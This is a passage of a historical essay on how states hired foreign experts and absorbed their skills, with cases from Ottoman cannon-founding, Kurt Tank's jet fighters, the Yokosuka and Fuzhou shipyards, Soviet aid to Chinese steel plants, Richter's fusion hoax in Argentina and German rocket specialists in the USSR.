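The later Ottoman gun industry needed far more inputs. Heywood's *The Activities of the State Cannon-Foundry (Tophane-i Amire) at Istanbul* analyses a register of metal and guns at the Tophane, the sultan's foundry. Between 1522 and 1526, the foundry cast 1,027 guns and an unstated number of siege cannon, weighing about 480 tons in total. Bostan counts 1,014 guns for roughly the same years. The empire had plenty of copper, especially around Kastamonu in northern Anatolia. Tin was harder to find, and three-fifths of the new tin recorded for these years came from Luigi Gritti, a Venetian businessman close to the grand vizier. About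 half of all the metal the foundry received was scrap, including burst guns, bells from conquered Rhodes and old pitch-boilers.

In a review of Agoston's book *Guns for the Sultan* (2005), the historian Salim Ayduz reports its finding that the Ottomans easily obtained the raw materials for guns and powder from their own lands. That was evidently true of copper but not of tin, which the sultan could afford to buy and the merchant Gritti was willing to sell.

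Nobody knows for certain how the Tophane began. The traveller Evliya Çelebi, writing two centuries later, credited Mehmed with establishing it. Kaçar (2022), in *Osmanlı Top Teknolojisinin Burgonya Dukalığı'na Aktarımı, 1457-1467*, mentions Heywood's disputed suggestion that the Ottomans took it over from the Genoese. If so, the Ottomans acquired an existing workshop as well as individual cannon founders.

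The Ottomans had clearly reached repeated production on the four-level scale by the 1520s, although Heywood could not establish where the foundry's workers came from or how many were foreign. There are signs of independent design much earlier. Kritovoulos recounts that during the siege Mehmed asked for a gun that could throw a stone high over Galata and down onto the ships in the harbour. The founders first told him that it was impossible to hit the ships from there, then built the new gun and sank a galleon with its second shot. Kritovoulos may have credited Mehmed with the idea to flatter him. A surviving bronze cannon of 1464 is better evidence. Ayduz (2003), in *The Cannon of Mehmed II*, describes it as made in two parts that screw together, and knows of no European precedent for it.

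By then other rulers were copying the Ottomans. Kaçar found "Turkish-style" guns in a Burgundian inventory compiled between 1458 and 1462. This shows that the duke of Burgundy was interested in such guns, but it doesn't prove Kaçar's claim that Ottoman artillery was ahead of its European counterparts. Ayduz also reports Agoston's more cautious finding that the Ottomans matched their European opponents in making cannon and stayed self-sufficient for centuries. That would put them at the top of the scale. Orban deserves little of the credit, since the Ottomans had guns before he arrived and several other founders worked alongside him.

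### Kurt Tank's two fighters

The German aircraft designer Kurt Tank led fighter projects in two host states that were short of different inputs. He had designed the Focke-Wulf 190, one of Germany's main fighters in the Second World War. In the late 1940s, Juan Perón's government in Argentina, which also paid for a failed nuclear fusion project, hired him and a group of his former colleagues.

At the state aircraft factory in Córdoba, Tank's team developed the Pulqui II, a swept-wing jet fighter that drew on their wartime designs. It first flew in June 1950 with an imported Rolls-Royce Nene engine. Argentina built only a handful of prototypes. The aircraft worked but was dangerous, and two pilots died in crashes. A coup in 1955 removed Perón, the project's patron, and Tank's team broke up. The Córdoba factory went on to make simpler aircraft, but Argentina never put a jet fighter of its own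 into production.

Tank moved to India, where he led the design of the HF-24 Marut at the state aircraft maker, Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL). The prototype flew on 17 June 1961. HAL eventually built 147 Maruts, including 18 two-seat trainers, according to FAS's *HF-24 Marut*, so India got much further than Argentina had.

But it never got the engine Tank had designed the aircraft for. According to MiGFlug's *HAL HF-24 Marut*, his team sized the airframe around the British Orpheus 12, which was still in development. The engine had an afterburner, a device that burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. Britain was funding it because of a NATO competition for a light attack aircraft, but stopped when the winner, the Italian Fiat G.91, used an Orpheus without an afterburner. The manufacturer, Bristol Siddeley, offered to finish the engine if India paid the remaining cost, and India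 declined. Accounts put that cost at about three million, but differ on whether it was in pounds or dollars. With hindsight the offer looks cheap, though India could not be sure that the money would produce a reliable engine.

HAL instead fitted the Marut with two Orpheus 703s, a type it already built under licence for a smaller fighter. Each produced more than a third less thrust than an afterburning Orpheus 12 would have. According to FAS, the Marut had excellent manoeuvrability but could barely exceed the speed of sound in level flight. Because the Marut was late, India also bought the Soviet Su-7 for ground attack. The Marut was still a usable weapon. Military Wiki's *HAL HF 24 Marut* reports that India lost none in air combat in its 1971 war with Pakistan, although ground fire brought down four.

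Bharat Rakshak's *HAL HF-24 Marut* lists two French engines and the RB-199 as alternatives that India considered, but the aircraft kept the Orpheus 703 throughout its fifteen years of service. In 1967 one Marut served as a flying test bed for the E-300, an engine that the Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner was developing in Egypt. Egypt was importing experts to develop its own fighter, but it abandoned the programme before the engine entered service.

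A second aircraft designer like Kurt Tank would have done little for the Marut, just as a second metal caster does little for a kingdom without bronze. A team of engine designers might have helped, since the scarce input can itself be another kind of expertise. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia and a weak source, the Indian government never approved such a team. Engine designers would also have needed special alloys, precision machinery and test facilities.

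The comparison between the two projects is imperfect because Tank came to India with several years of experience in Argentina, and the Marut was a different aircraft. But in Argentina he had an engine and lost his political support, while in India he had enough support to get his design into production, but without the engine he had planned for. Neither project failed because he lacked skill in designing fighters, though the crashes in Córdoba suggest his skill had limits.

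The project left India with a factory that had built a jet fighter in quantity. Hancock, in *Today In Aviation History*, credits the Marut with laying the groundwork for later projects such as the Tejas, India's current light fighter. That link is hard to judge, because the Tejas first flew in 2001, forty years after the Marut. It is clearer that India was still buying engines for its own fighter abroad more than sixty years after Tank's prototype flew. In March 2025 the American company GE Aerospace delivered the first of 99 engines for a new version of the Tejas, as its manager Shawn Warren (2025) announced.

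## Absorptive capacity: how local staff take over from foreigners

Hindustan Aeronautics kept building Kurt Tank's fighter for several years after he left India in 1967. How much of a foreign expert's work local people can take over depends on their absorptive capacity.

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) made the term widely known. It defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that this ability depends largely on how much related knowledge the firm already has.

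Their argument starts with individual learners. People store new ideas by linking them to ideas they already hold, so a well-prepared student learns more from the same lesson. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. But learners who stop practising one kind of problem before they have mastered it carry little of what they learned over to the next kind. A foreign teacher who goes home too early may therefore leave local staff with very little they can apply to new problems.

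An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its members know. Firms often rely on a few "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring, because newcomers are slow to fit in and need competent colleagues who know the firm's own problems and routines. In the small kingdom without guns, a hired gun-founder would achieve more with bell-casters than with farmhands, even if he taught both groups equally well.

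A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may also fail to notice when the field becomes important, and by then catching up costs more. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) applies the concept of absorptive capacity to a whole country. It distinguishes this from innovative capacity, the ability to carry out original research and turn it into new products. Applying the concept to history can become circular, because it explains nothing if the only evidence that a country had absorptive capacity is that it succeeded. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the country's schools, its existing industries or what its engineers could do after the foreigners left.

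### Two yards under French direction

In the 1860s Japan and China each hired a Frenchman to build a modern naval yard and train local people to run it. Oguri Tadamasa, an official of the shogun's government who had seen the Washington Navy Yard in 1860, initiated the Japanese project. He first sought American help, but the United States was fighting its civil war, so he turned to France. According to Chevalier's *Yokosuka, à l'aube du Japon moderne* (2023), the French chose Léonce Verny, a naval engineer who was 27 when he left for Japan. In China the governor-general Zuo Zongtang hired Prosper Giquel, a French naval officer who had worked for the Chinese customs service and fought for the Qing dynasty against the Taiping rebels.

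| | Yokosuka | Fuzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1865 | 1866 |
| Planned cost | 2.4 million dollars over four years | 3 million taels over five years (about 4 million dollars) |
| Foreign staff | About 45, nearly all French | About 50, mostly French |
| Director's pay | Reportedly 10,000 dollars a year | 1,000 taels a month (over 16,000 dollars a year) |
| Main ships under the foreign director | One warship launched in 1875, another vessel under construction | 15 steamships |
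| Foreign direction ended | Early 1876 | February 1874 |

Giquel's contract tied the foreigners' bonuses to teaching. The five-year term began only when the ironworks opened in 1869. By its end, Chinese workers had to be able to build ships and engines from plans, and Chinese officers had to be able to navigate. If they could, Giquel and his French deputy would each receive 24,000 taels, equal to two years' pay, and the rest of the European staff would share 60,000. Such a bonus partly addresses Desouza's concern that an expert who teaches everything he knows destroys his own market value.

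The Fuzhou yard ran a French-language school for shipbuilding and engineering and an English-language school for navigation and ship handling. Its first ship, launched in 1869, had an imported engine, but within two years the yard had built its own. In 1873 the Chinese director, Shen Baozhen, began testing whether the workers could manage alone. The Europeans withdrew from the workshops, and Chinese foremen had to complete the work from the drawings. They passed, and nearly all the foreigners left early in 1874 with their bonuses. Much of what historians know about these results comes from Giquel, who had money and a reputation at stake, but the yard continued to launch ships after he left.

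Hashimoto (1999), in *Introducing a French Technological System*, stresses that Verny set up the whole technical complex that a shipbuilding enterprise needs, as well as the dockyard. The yard completed its first dry dock in 1871. Its school took four pupils in 1866 and four more in 1867, closed during the upheaval in which the shogun fell, and reopened in 1870. Pupils learned basic mathematics and science as well as engineering. The school's graduates became an important group of naval engineers, according to a passage from Hashimoto that Old Tokyo quotes.

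In 1878 a Japanese crew sailed Yokosuka's first warship, the Seiki, a wooden vessel of about 900 tons, to Europe. Japanese managers ran the yard after Verny left, but they kept some French teachers until the 1890s, and in 1886 the navy hired another French designer, Émile Bertin. Yokosuka took about six years to build the Hashidate, one of three large cruisers he designed, while French yards finished her two sister ships in three to four. By 1906 Yokosuka had launched the battleship Satsuma, a Japanese design that used many imported parts and materials. The yard therefore took about thirty years to move from repeated production to designing a battleship independently.

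Fuzhou began designing its own ships sooner than its reputation suggests. In 1876, two years after Giquel's team left, the yard launched a small gunboat that its own graduates had designed. In 1877 about thirty students went to France and Britain for further training. Some who returned from France led the construction of the Pingyuan, a steel-hulled armoured ship launched in 1888. Its design was adapted from a French type, but the yard had still progressed from wooden hulls to steel armoured ships without a foreign director.

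### Japan's hired foreigners

Yokosuka was an early part of a much larger programme. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, report that the Japanese government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers (*oyatoi gaikokujin*, or "hired foreigners"). They supplied 9,506 person-years of work, or about four years each. More than half of that time went to schools and to the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. A Japanese purchasing agent who was shipping a machine home used the term "a live machine" for an instructor to accompany it.

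In 1874 the Japanese government employed about 520 foreigners and paid them 2.27 million yen, or nearly 4,400 yen each. Juhász and colleagues report that the foreigners cost about 2 per cent of government spending in 1876. That was equal to half of the Ministry of Education's budget. Some popular accounts put the cost at a third of the national budget, which can't be right if the 2 per cent figure is correct. The larger figure may come from the budget of a single ministry.

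Most contracts ran for two or three years, and officials did not want the foreigners to settle permanently. The officials planned for young Japanese to take over after studying abroad or at one of the new colleges. Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, headed the Imperial College of Engineering, founded in 1871. Its students learned in English from British engineering manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies. The foreigners trained their own replacements, some of whom could then teach others in Japanese. The government ended the contract system in 1899.

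Japan also expanded schooling, which enlarged the pool of people who could be trained. In 1874 about 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls attended school, and by 1890 some 91 per cent of boys and 72 per cent of girls were enrolled in elementary school. Compulsory schooling cannot explain the first engineers at Yokosuka, who started before it existed. It mattered more later, when factories needed thousands of workers who could follow written instructions.

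### What China's defeats say about Fuzhou

In August 1884, during a war over Vietnam, French warships destroyed most of the Chinese squadron at Fuzhou in about an hour and then shelled the shipyard there. Ten years later, Japan's navy defeated China's northern fleet. Many writers have concluded from these defeats that Japan learned from its foreign engineers and China did not.

The defeat of 1884 is weak evidence for that. The Chinese ships were mostly wooden, and they faced the navy of a leading producer. Yokosuka's few ships would probably have done no better. The French had entered the harbour before hostilities began, and the Chinese commanders had orders not to fire first. Zhang Peilun, the official in charge, was a scholar without naval experience. China had several regional fleets under different officials, and most of the other commanders kept their ships away.

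The war of 1894–95 mainly tested imported ships. China's two strongest battleships came from Germany, and most of Japan's best cruisers came from Britain and France. Each fleet also had a large ship built at home, Japan's Hashidate and China's Pingyuan. The Pingyuan hit the Japanese flagship with a heavy shell at the Battle of the Yalu River in 1894. Japan captured her the next year and kept her in service until she struck a mine in 1904, which it probably would not have done if she had been badly built. Many of the Chinese captains at the Yalu were graduates of Fuzhou's navigation school. Their defeat may reflect on their training or leadership, but it is not evidence about the engineers.

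The historian Benjamin Elman has argued that later writers judged the whole Chinese effort by its failure in 1895, and that many observers had rated Fuzhou above Yokosuka until the 1880s. David Pong, who studied the Fuzhou yard's finances, blames much of the failure on how China funded the yard. Its money came mainly from monthly payments out of Fujian's customs revenue, and by 1874 it had cost over five million taels instead of the planned three. The payments later fell badly into arrears. Some officials wanted to end shipbuilding, and Li Hongzhang, who built up the northern fleet, preferred to buy large warships abroad.

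Juhász and colleagues calculate that by 1884 Japan collected eight times as much tax per head as China. But China had about ten times as many people, so the two countries' total revenues were similar. A dockyard costs no more in a populous country, so China could have afforded one. Its problem was that provinces controlled much of the money and had little reason to pay for ships that would defend other provinces' coasts. The difference per head matters more for schools, because the cost of schooling rises with the number of children.

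Learning at Fuzhou still had limits. The yard imported much of its metal, worked largely from French types, and had few experienced designers until its students returned from Europe. In the late 1890s it hired a second French team. Irregular funding also slows learning, because engineers who build a ship only every year or two get little practice. The evidence is consistent with the staff having learned well in a country that had few other engineers and did not pay reliably for their work. Giquel's pupils had much less outside help than Verny's, who could draw on a growing number of Japanese engineers beyond the dockyard.

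### Manuals in the local language

Foreign teachers could reach only a few thousand Japanese directly, but anyone who could read and afford a translated manual could learn from it. Translators first had to create the vocabulary. Japanese had no word for the telegraph until 1866, when a translator combined the characters for "electric" and "message". The government commissioned English–Japanese dictionaries, partly so that translators would all use the same terms. Of the translators of technical books from 1870 to 1885 whom Juhász and colleagues could identify, 74 per cent worked for the government. The National Diet Library's holdings of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

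Juhász and colleagues tested whether these books helped industry. They reasoned that a yarn-maker had more to gain from British technical writing than a spice-grower. To measure how much each industry stood to gain, they compared the words in its English manuals with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If P lists how often each word occurs in the patents, giving less weight to common words, and M does the same for an industry's manuals, the score is

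similarity = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

The score is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no words. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. The measure does not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, a choice that might have favoured industries that were already promising.

The economists compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the years just before 1910. In Japan, an industry with a score one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between industries) had export growth about 12 percentage points a year faster and estimated productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster. Countries that spoke English, French, German or Italian, the languages with the most technical books in 1870, showed a similar but smaller pattern for exports. Elsewhere, high-scoring industries grew more slowly than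 the others on average. They also grew more slowly in Japan between 1875 and 1880, when few technical books existed in Japanese, but the pattern had clearly reversed by 1895.

This is good evidence that codified knowledge can matter a great deal, which the laser study might cast doubt on. However, the main Japanese estimate covers only 71 industries, and the score explains about a ninth of the variation in their export growth. Many of these industries started from almost nothing, which makes very high growth rates easier to reach.

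It is harder to separate the effect of the books from that of the teachers. Juhász and colleagues point out that by 1875, long before industrial exports took off, Japan had carried out many of its reforms and passed its peak in hiring foreigners. But those foreigners' students needed time to graduate and rise to positions where they could choose machines and run factories, so a delay of ten to fifteen years is about what one would expect if the teachers mattered too. The two probably reinforced each other, since many students learned from foreign teachers and British manuals at the same time. Juhász and colleagues also cite research which found that Japanese cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer in the 1890s used different methods and were more productive.

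China's stock of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, many of them translations from Russian, but average income in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign for rapid industrialisation, and conclude that codified knowledge may be necessary for industrial growth but is not sufficient.

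### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

During the same decade, the Soviet Union helped China build whole factories, supplying the machines, drawings and instructors. The plan became known as the 156 Projects, although only 139 were completed in the end. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses the plan to study what training adds to machinery, which most cases leave unclear.

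One study followed 304 Chinese steel plants for four decades. Planners meant every plant to get both Soviet machinery and Soviet instructors, who would stay for about three years. Engineers were to study mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as production methods. Supervisors would learn planning and quality control, and technicians would learn to run the new machines. Fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the equipment. The instructors were delayed because they first had to learn to use the machines themselves and wait for interpreters who were still studying Chinese. When the Soviet Union abruptly ended its help in July 1960, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and were still using old Chinese equipment.

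Three Chinese steel plants were meant to copy the same Soviet works, but only Baotou received both its blast furnace and its instructors. Tangshan received its furnace, but the instructors had to go home before reaching it. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. Clark, a specialist in Chinese and Soviet industry who visited in the early 1960s, saw high-quality steel and systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan he found workers copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping much of their output. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

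The averages for all 304 plants show a similar pattern. Plants with Soviet machines but no training produced 12 per cent more steel after seven years than plants with neither. The advantage then shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants with both machines and training produced 7.9 per cent more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after twenty and 48.7 per cent more after forty. Productivity changed in much the same way.

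The widening gap fits Cohen and Levinthal's claim that learning is cumulative. The Soviet furnaces of the 1950s eventually became obsolete at every plant, but in the 1960s and 1970s only the plants with trained staff developed new steelmaking processes and replaced the Soviet equipment with modern machinery. After China opened to foreign trade in 1978, these plants relied less on Western machinery and exported more high-quality steel than the plants that had received only machines. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive.

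This comparison is fair only if luck decided which plants received what. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the three groups in size, output, staff, location or planned delivery dates before the transfers, and the government did not give any one group more inputs or loans afterwards. The results also hold without Manchuria, where some plants stood on the sites of older Japanese works. But actual delivery dates could differ from planned ones, and instructors usually came after the machines, so the trained plants may have been further along for reasons that the records do not show.

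Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that others in the industry had checked, and customers could compare the reported steel with what they received. These checks reduce the risk of exaggeration but do not remove it. The study also includes no plants that received Soviet training without Soviet machines, so Giorcelli and Li could not estimate what the instructors would have achieved with the old equipment. The training combined practical skill with textbook science and management, so the 48.7 per cent figure does not measure the effect of tacit knowledge alone. Steelmaking was also a mature industry by then, and training could help more or less with a technology that changes every year.

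The sudden end of Soviet help did lasting damage. The departing experts took the technical documents with them, and China could not yet copy the plants or their machinery by itself. A Western embargo left it to work almost alone for about twenty years. Output at the plants that had received nothing stayed mostly flat. Nine plants were luckier because they had completed 32 to 35 months of their planned 36-month courses.

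China's nuclear weapons programme recovered much faster. The Soviet Union had helped start it, but refused in 1959 to hand over a sample bomb and then withdrew its nuclear experts along with the others. China tested its own bomb in October 1964. Several of its leading weapons scientists had earned doctorates in Europe or the United States, and the government gave the programme priority over almost everything else. The government could assemble its best physicists to build a single weapon, but it did not have enough trained engineers for hundreds of steel plants.

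## Choosing, directing and keeping foreign experts

China's leading weapons scientists could judge a Soviet adviser because several of them had doctorates in related subjects. Most host states are less able to do this. A ruler looks abroad for an expert because his own country lacks the knowledge, which also makes it hard for him to judge anyone who claims to have it.

Before hiring a foreign expert, a government has to tell real experts from cranks and swindlers. Once the work has begun, it has to judge whether the expert is making progress, although any delay may have an innocent explanation that it cannot assess. It also has to keep the expert until local people have learned the job. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party depends on another who knows more about the task.

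Suppose that over many years a hundred men offer to cast guns for a small kingdom without a gun industry, and only ten of them can do it. If the king interviews them himself, he hires nine of the ten real founders but also 45 of the other ninety, because a confident boaster sounds much like a master. Only one in six of the men he hires can cast a gun. If a bell-caster does the interviews instead, and hires the same nine founders but only nine boasters, the share rises to half. Since the other half still cannot cast a gun, the king also has to check their work.

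Some work is easy to check. Mehmed II could see whether Orban's gun fired, and the French director at Fuzhou earned his bonus only when Chinese workers could build ships from plans. A long research project, however, may go years without producing anything a layman can judge.

### The fusion project on Huemul Island

Argentina had a few people who could judge a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) counts about fifteen physicists there early in the decade, including advanced students. The best known was Enrique Gaviola, who had trained in Göttingen and Berlin. In 1946 he proposed a national research commission that would also study the peaceful use of atomic energy. President Juan Perón wanted it under military control, and Gaviola objected. Perón had also begun a purge of the universities that removed more than a thousand professors, so he was on bad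 terms with many of the people who could have advised him.

Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, arrived in Argentina in August 1948 to join Kurt Tank's aircraft engineers, and eight days later Tank introduced him to President Perón. Richter proposed to generate power by nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that heats the Sun. Nobody had yet achieved controlled fusion. Perón later told reporters that Richter had needed only half an hour to teach him the secrets of the subject. *Los inicios de la física experimental en la Argentina de Perón (1946-1955)* (Hurtado and Souza, 2019) reports that Richter put the cost at six million dollars. Santos Mayo, a physicist who studied in Argentina during Perón's rule, thought the president was inclined to believe that any German scientist's project would succeed (*More on the Value of Ronald Richter’s Work*, 2004). Tank was qualified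 to recommend an aircraft engineer but not to judge a fusion project, and he had met Richter only briefly before they left Europe.

Richter began work at Tank's site in Córdoba. When a fire destroyed some of his equipment in early 1949, he blamed saboteurs and demanded a place safe from spies. He then went on a foreign tour that amounted to a threat to leave. Perón gave him Huemul Island, in a lake at the foot of the Andes. Construction there used so much brick and cement that the rest of the country ran short. The isolation that protected Richter from spies also kept away people who might have checked his work.

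In August 1950 Colonel Enrique González, who handled the project's administration, wrote to Gaviola that the new atomic energy commission hoped for his help. Gaviola offered to become its scientific adviser. Hurtado and Souza found no sign that he got a reply.

On 16 February 1951 Richter claimed to have achieved fusion by sending an electric spark through lithium and hydrogen. He inferred the temperature from a photograph of the light produced. A technician warned that the photographic plate had probably tilted by accident, but Richter refused to repeat the experiment and had the reactor taken apart a week later. On 24 March Perón announced success to the world's press and promised energy in containers the size of a milk bottle.

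Foreign scientists called Richter's work "the baloney bomb", according to Time's *Science* column, and few American physicists had heard of him. Manfred von Ardenne, in whose German laboratory Richter had worked, warned that he confused fantasy with reality. Perón, who gave Richter a gold medal, had some reason to distrust such critics. Ardenne was by then working for the Soviet Union, and hostile coverage in an American magazine had helped to stop an earlier Argentine plan to bring in Werner Heisenberg, one of Germany's leading physicists.

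Officials close to the project lost faith before Perón did. According to an article published by Centro Naval, the Argentine naval officers' club, González consulted Gaviola and then formed a review commission, which expressed grave doubts. In February 1952 González told Perón that either he or Richter had to go, and Perón let González go. His successor, the naval officer Pedro Iraolagoitía, soon shared González's doubts and persuaded Perón to order another inspection.

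José Balseiro, a young physicist studying in Manchester, came home to take part. The other members were Iraolagoitía, two engineers and a priest. They watched demonstrations on the island from 5 to 8 September 1952. Balseiro reported that fusion needed a temperature of around 40 million degrees, while Richter's electric arc could have reached 100,000 at most. Richter's radiation detectors jumped whenever the spark fired, even with no fuel in the reactor. The visitors' own detectors registered very little. Richter's instruments were presumably reacting to the spark itself.

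The government let Richter reply and asked two other physicists, Richard Gans and Antonio Rodríguez, to assess both sides, and they also found against him. On 22 November soldiers occupied the island and discovered that many of the instruments were not connected. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) relayed an unconfirmed report that all three hundred workers had lost their jobs. A later official commission put the cost at 62.5 million pesos, or about $15 million at the time. Mayo gives $300 million in mid-1950s money, which is far too high if the commission was right.

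### What the reviewers needed to know

Mayo believes, probably correctly, that the affair would never have happened if the government had asked qualified local scientists at the start. Balseiro had no idea how to build a fusion reactor, but to check the claim he only had to know roughly how hot one must get and see what the detectors did without fuel. Checking the claim was so much easier than achieving fusion that even a country with a few dozen physicists had enough of them to do it.

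But their knowledge was useless until they could see the machines, bring their own instruments and report to someone who would act. A layman can at least notice when an expert refuses these conditions. In 1951 Richter refused to show his reactors to Cornelis Bakker, a leading Dutch nuclear physicist who was visiting Argentina to discuss a sale of research equipment, but Perón still bought the equipment.

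Local experts may also be biased against a foreigner who gets the money they wanted. Gaviola said he would serve only as a member of Richter's "firing squad", which Perón could easily have put down to jealousy. Balseiro was not a complete outsider either, since he had worked in Gaviola's observatory. But he based his case on measurements that others could repeat, and the government had separate reviewers examine it along with Richter's reply, which is a good way to use judges who have interests of their own.

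People still disagree about whether Richter was lying. *Proyecto Huemul*, an article by the international fusion project ITER, describes a 2003 debate between two physicists. One defended some of Richter's ideas as new, while the other could not decide whether he had been an impostor or a crank. Mario Mariscotti, who interviewed Richter at length for a book, thought him capable of great self-delusion. If Richter did believe his own claims, a contract that paid only for results would not have deterred him, because he would have expected to deliver them.

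Richter admitted no students to his laboratory, so he left no trained successors. The reviewers made better use of the site's equipment. Gaviola proposed a physics school in nearby Bariloche, and Balseiro opened it in August 1955 with 15 students.

### The Germans taken to the Soviet Union

Richter got his island by threatening to leave. The Soviet Union made sure that its German experts could not make such threats.

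In 1945 Soviet recruiters slipped into the American zone of Germany to approach the engineers who had built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. They offered high salaries, food and the chance to stay in Germany, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* recounts. Few accepted, and the most important of those who did was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the missile's control system who had turned down an American offer. Historians have suggested that his left-wing views influenced his decision.

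In the early hours of 22 October 1946, Soviet officers with interpreters and armed soldiers went to the specialists' homes in the Soviet zone and ordered them to pack. The historian Christoph Mick writes in *Serving Two Dictators* that trains took away some 2,300 experts and their families that night, and that about 3,000 experts went to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1947. Only a minority had been willing to go, and only for a limited time. Even some of them saw the deportation as a breach of contract and an insult.

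Estimates of the number of rocket specialists among them range from under 200 to about 300. RussianSpaceWeb, a website on the history of Soviet rocketry, gives 177, of whom 136 worked for NII-88, the new Soviet missile institute. The institute sent 73 of its Germans straight to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 200 miles north-west of Moscow. Most of the others had joined them by mid-1948, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*.

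The Soviet armaments minister described the Germans' work in a secret report to Lavrenty Beria, one of Stalin's most powerful deputies (Ustinov, 1951, *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria*). He wrote that in 1947 they helped to restore the V-2's technical documents, install machinery brought from Germany and assemble ten missiles from German parts. They also gave considerable help with the test flights that autumn. Over the next two years they worked on designs for four new missiles, two with a range of 3,000 kilometres. The institute judged the larger designs too unwieldy and stopped work on them. In 1950 and 1951 the Germans mainly made simulators and measuring instruments.

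Ustinov concluded that the German specialists no longer gave substantial help because they had been cut off from modern science and technology for so long. The Soviet government was responsible for this isolation. Mick describes how it confined them to narrow tasks, kept them away from Soviet life and gave most of them little say in what they researched. Soviet specialists had some say in their research and could also feel that they were serving their country.

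The Soviets isolated the Germans because any who went home could tell the Americans what they had seen. But experts who aren't allowed to learn about current work soon have little to add to it, so the Germans became less useful the longer they stayed. After 1951 the authorities barred them from important projects and held them for about another eighteen months, so that their knowledge would be out of date when they left. Most left in June 1952. Gröttrup left in November 1953 and gave the CIA a report in 1954, as the Soviets had feared. A few specialists in other groups had to stay until 1958.

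Historians disagree about how much the rocket group contributed. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, concluded that Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet missile designer, made very little use of German expertise after 1947. An article in War on the Rocks reports that the programme continued to rely heavily on Germans, especially for guidance, after one of the first missiles launched in October 1947 strayed as far as 180 kilometres from its path. The German historian Matthias Uhl also argues that the transfer of German technology played a large part in building the Soviet missile industry. Some later Soviet missiles had conical bodies like those the Germans had proposed in 1949.

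The witnesses also had interests of their own: Soviet officials wanted the credit for their engineers, and the Germans who returned home wanted some of it for themselves. Similar shapes in German and Soviet designs do not prove copying, because engineers with the same problem often find the same answer. The evidence that the Germans helped substantially up to 1947 is strong, since even Ustinov acknowledged it. How much their later designs influenced Korolev remains uncertain, though Ustinov wrote that some of the Germans' work had gone into Soviet models.

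The deportation could have succeeded even if the Germans contributed little later. The Soviet Union had capable rocket engineers who needed help mostly with one German missile, the V-2, and they learned it quickly. They launched the first satellite in 1957, after nearly all of Gröttrup's group had returned to Germany. The United States took longer to launch one, although it had Wernher von Braun and most of the leading V-2 engineers. It had given them little to do for several years, but it let their families join them and later made many of them citizens. Von Braun stayed and led the development of the rocket that took Americans to the Moon.

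Coerced experts could also do original work. The Soviet aircraft industry received nearly 1,400 specialists, by far the largest group. Ferdinand Brandner, who later designed engines in Egypt, played a major role in developing the turboprop engine of the Soviet Tu-95 bomber. Mick found that some scientists would work for any state that let them pursue their projects, and that German team leaders could influence decisions if they had a powerful Soviet patron. Coercion can therefore bring in experts quickly and get useful work from them, but it is less suited to a state that needs foreigners to teach its people for ten or twenty years.

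### Interference and oversight in nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes provide the best evidence on management, because scholars have compared many of them. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that political interference often ruins these programmes. Scientists and engineers work well when they can choose their methods, admit mistakes and criticise each other's results. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to set impossible deadlines, promote favourites and punish people who bring bad news, and the staff then hide problems or lose interest.

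In *Botching the Bomb*, an article of the same year, Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons programmes before 1970. All of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. The later countries were mostly poorer and faced stricter export controls, so interference may explain only part of the difference. Stalin's case also fits Hymans's argument poorly, since he terrified his officials and still got a bomb in four years.

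Iraq is one of Hymans's main examples. Around 1980 Saddam Hussein's government jailed two of the country's leading nuclear scientists. One later came back to lead the secret weapons programme. The other refused to work on a bomb and spent eleven years in prison.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, compared the nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya in *Unclear Physics* (2016), using new documents and interviews with participants. She puts more weight on state capacity, including whether a ruler has institutions for monitoring his scientists' work. In her account, Saddam's programme drifted for much of the 1980s because nobody supervised it closely. Tighter management then sped it up, and it was making real progress when the Gulf War ended it in 1991. Libya never came close to matching that progress. Muammar Gaddafi had weakened the state's administration and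 had few trained scientists. He bought equipment from a black-market network, but much of it was still in boxes when he gave up the programme in 2003.

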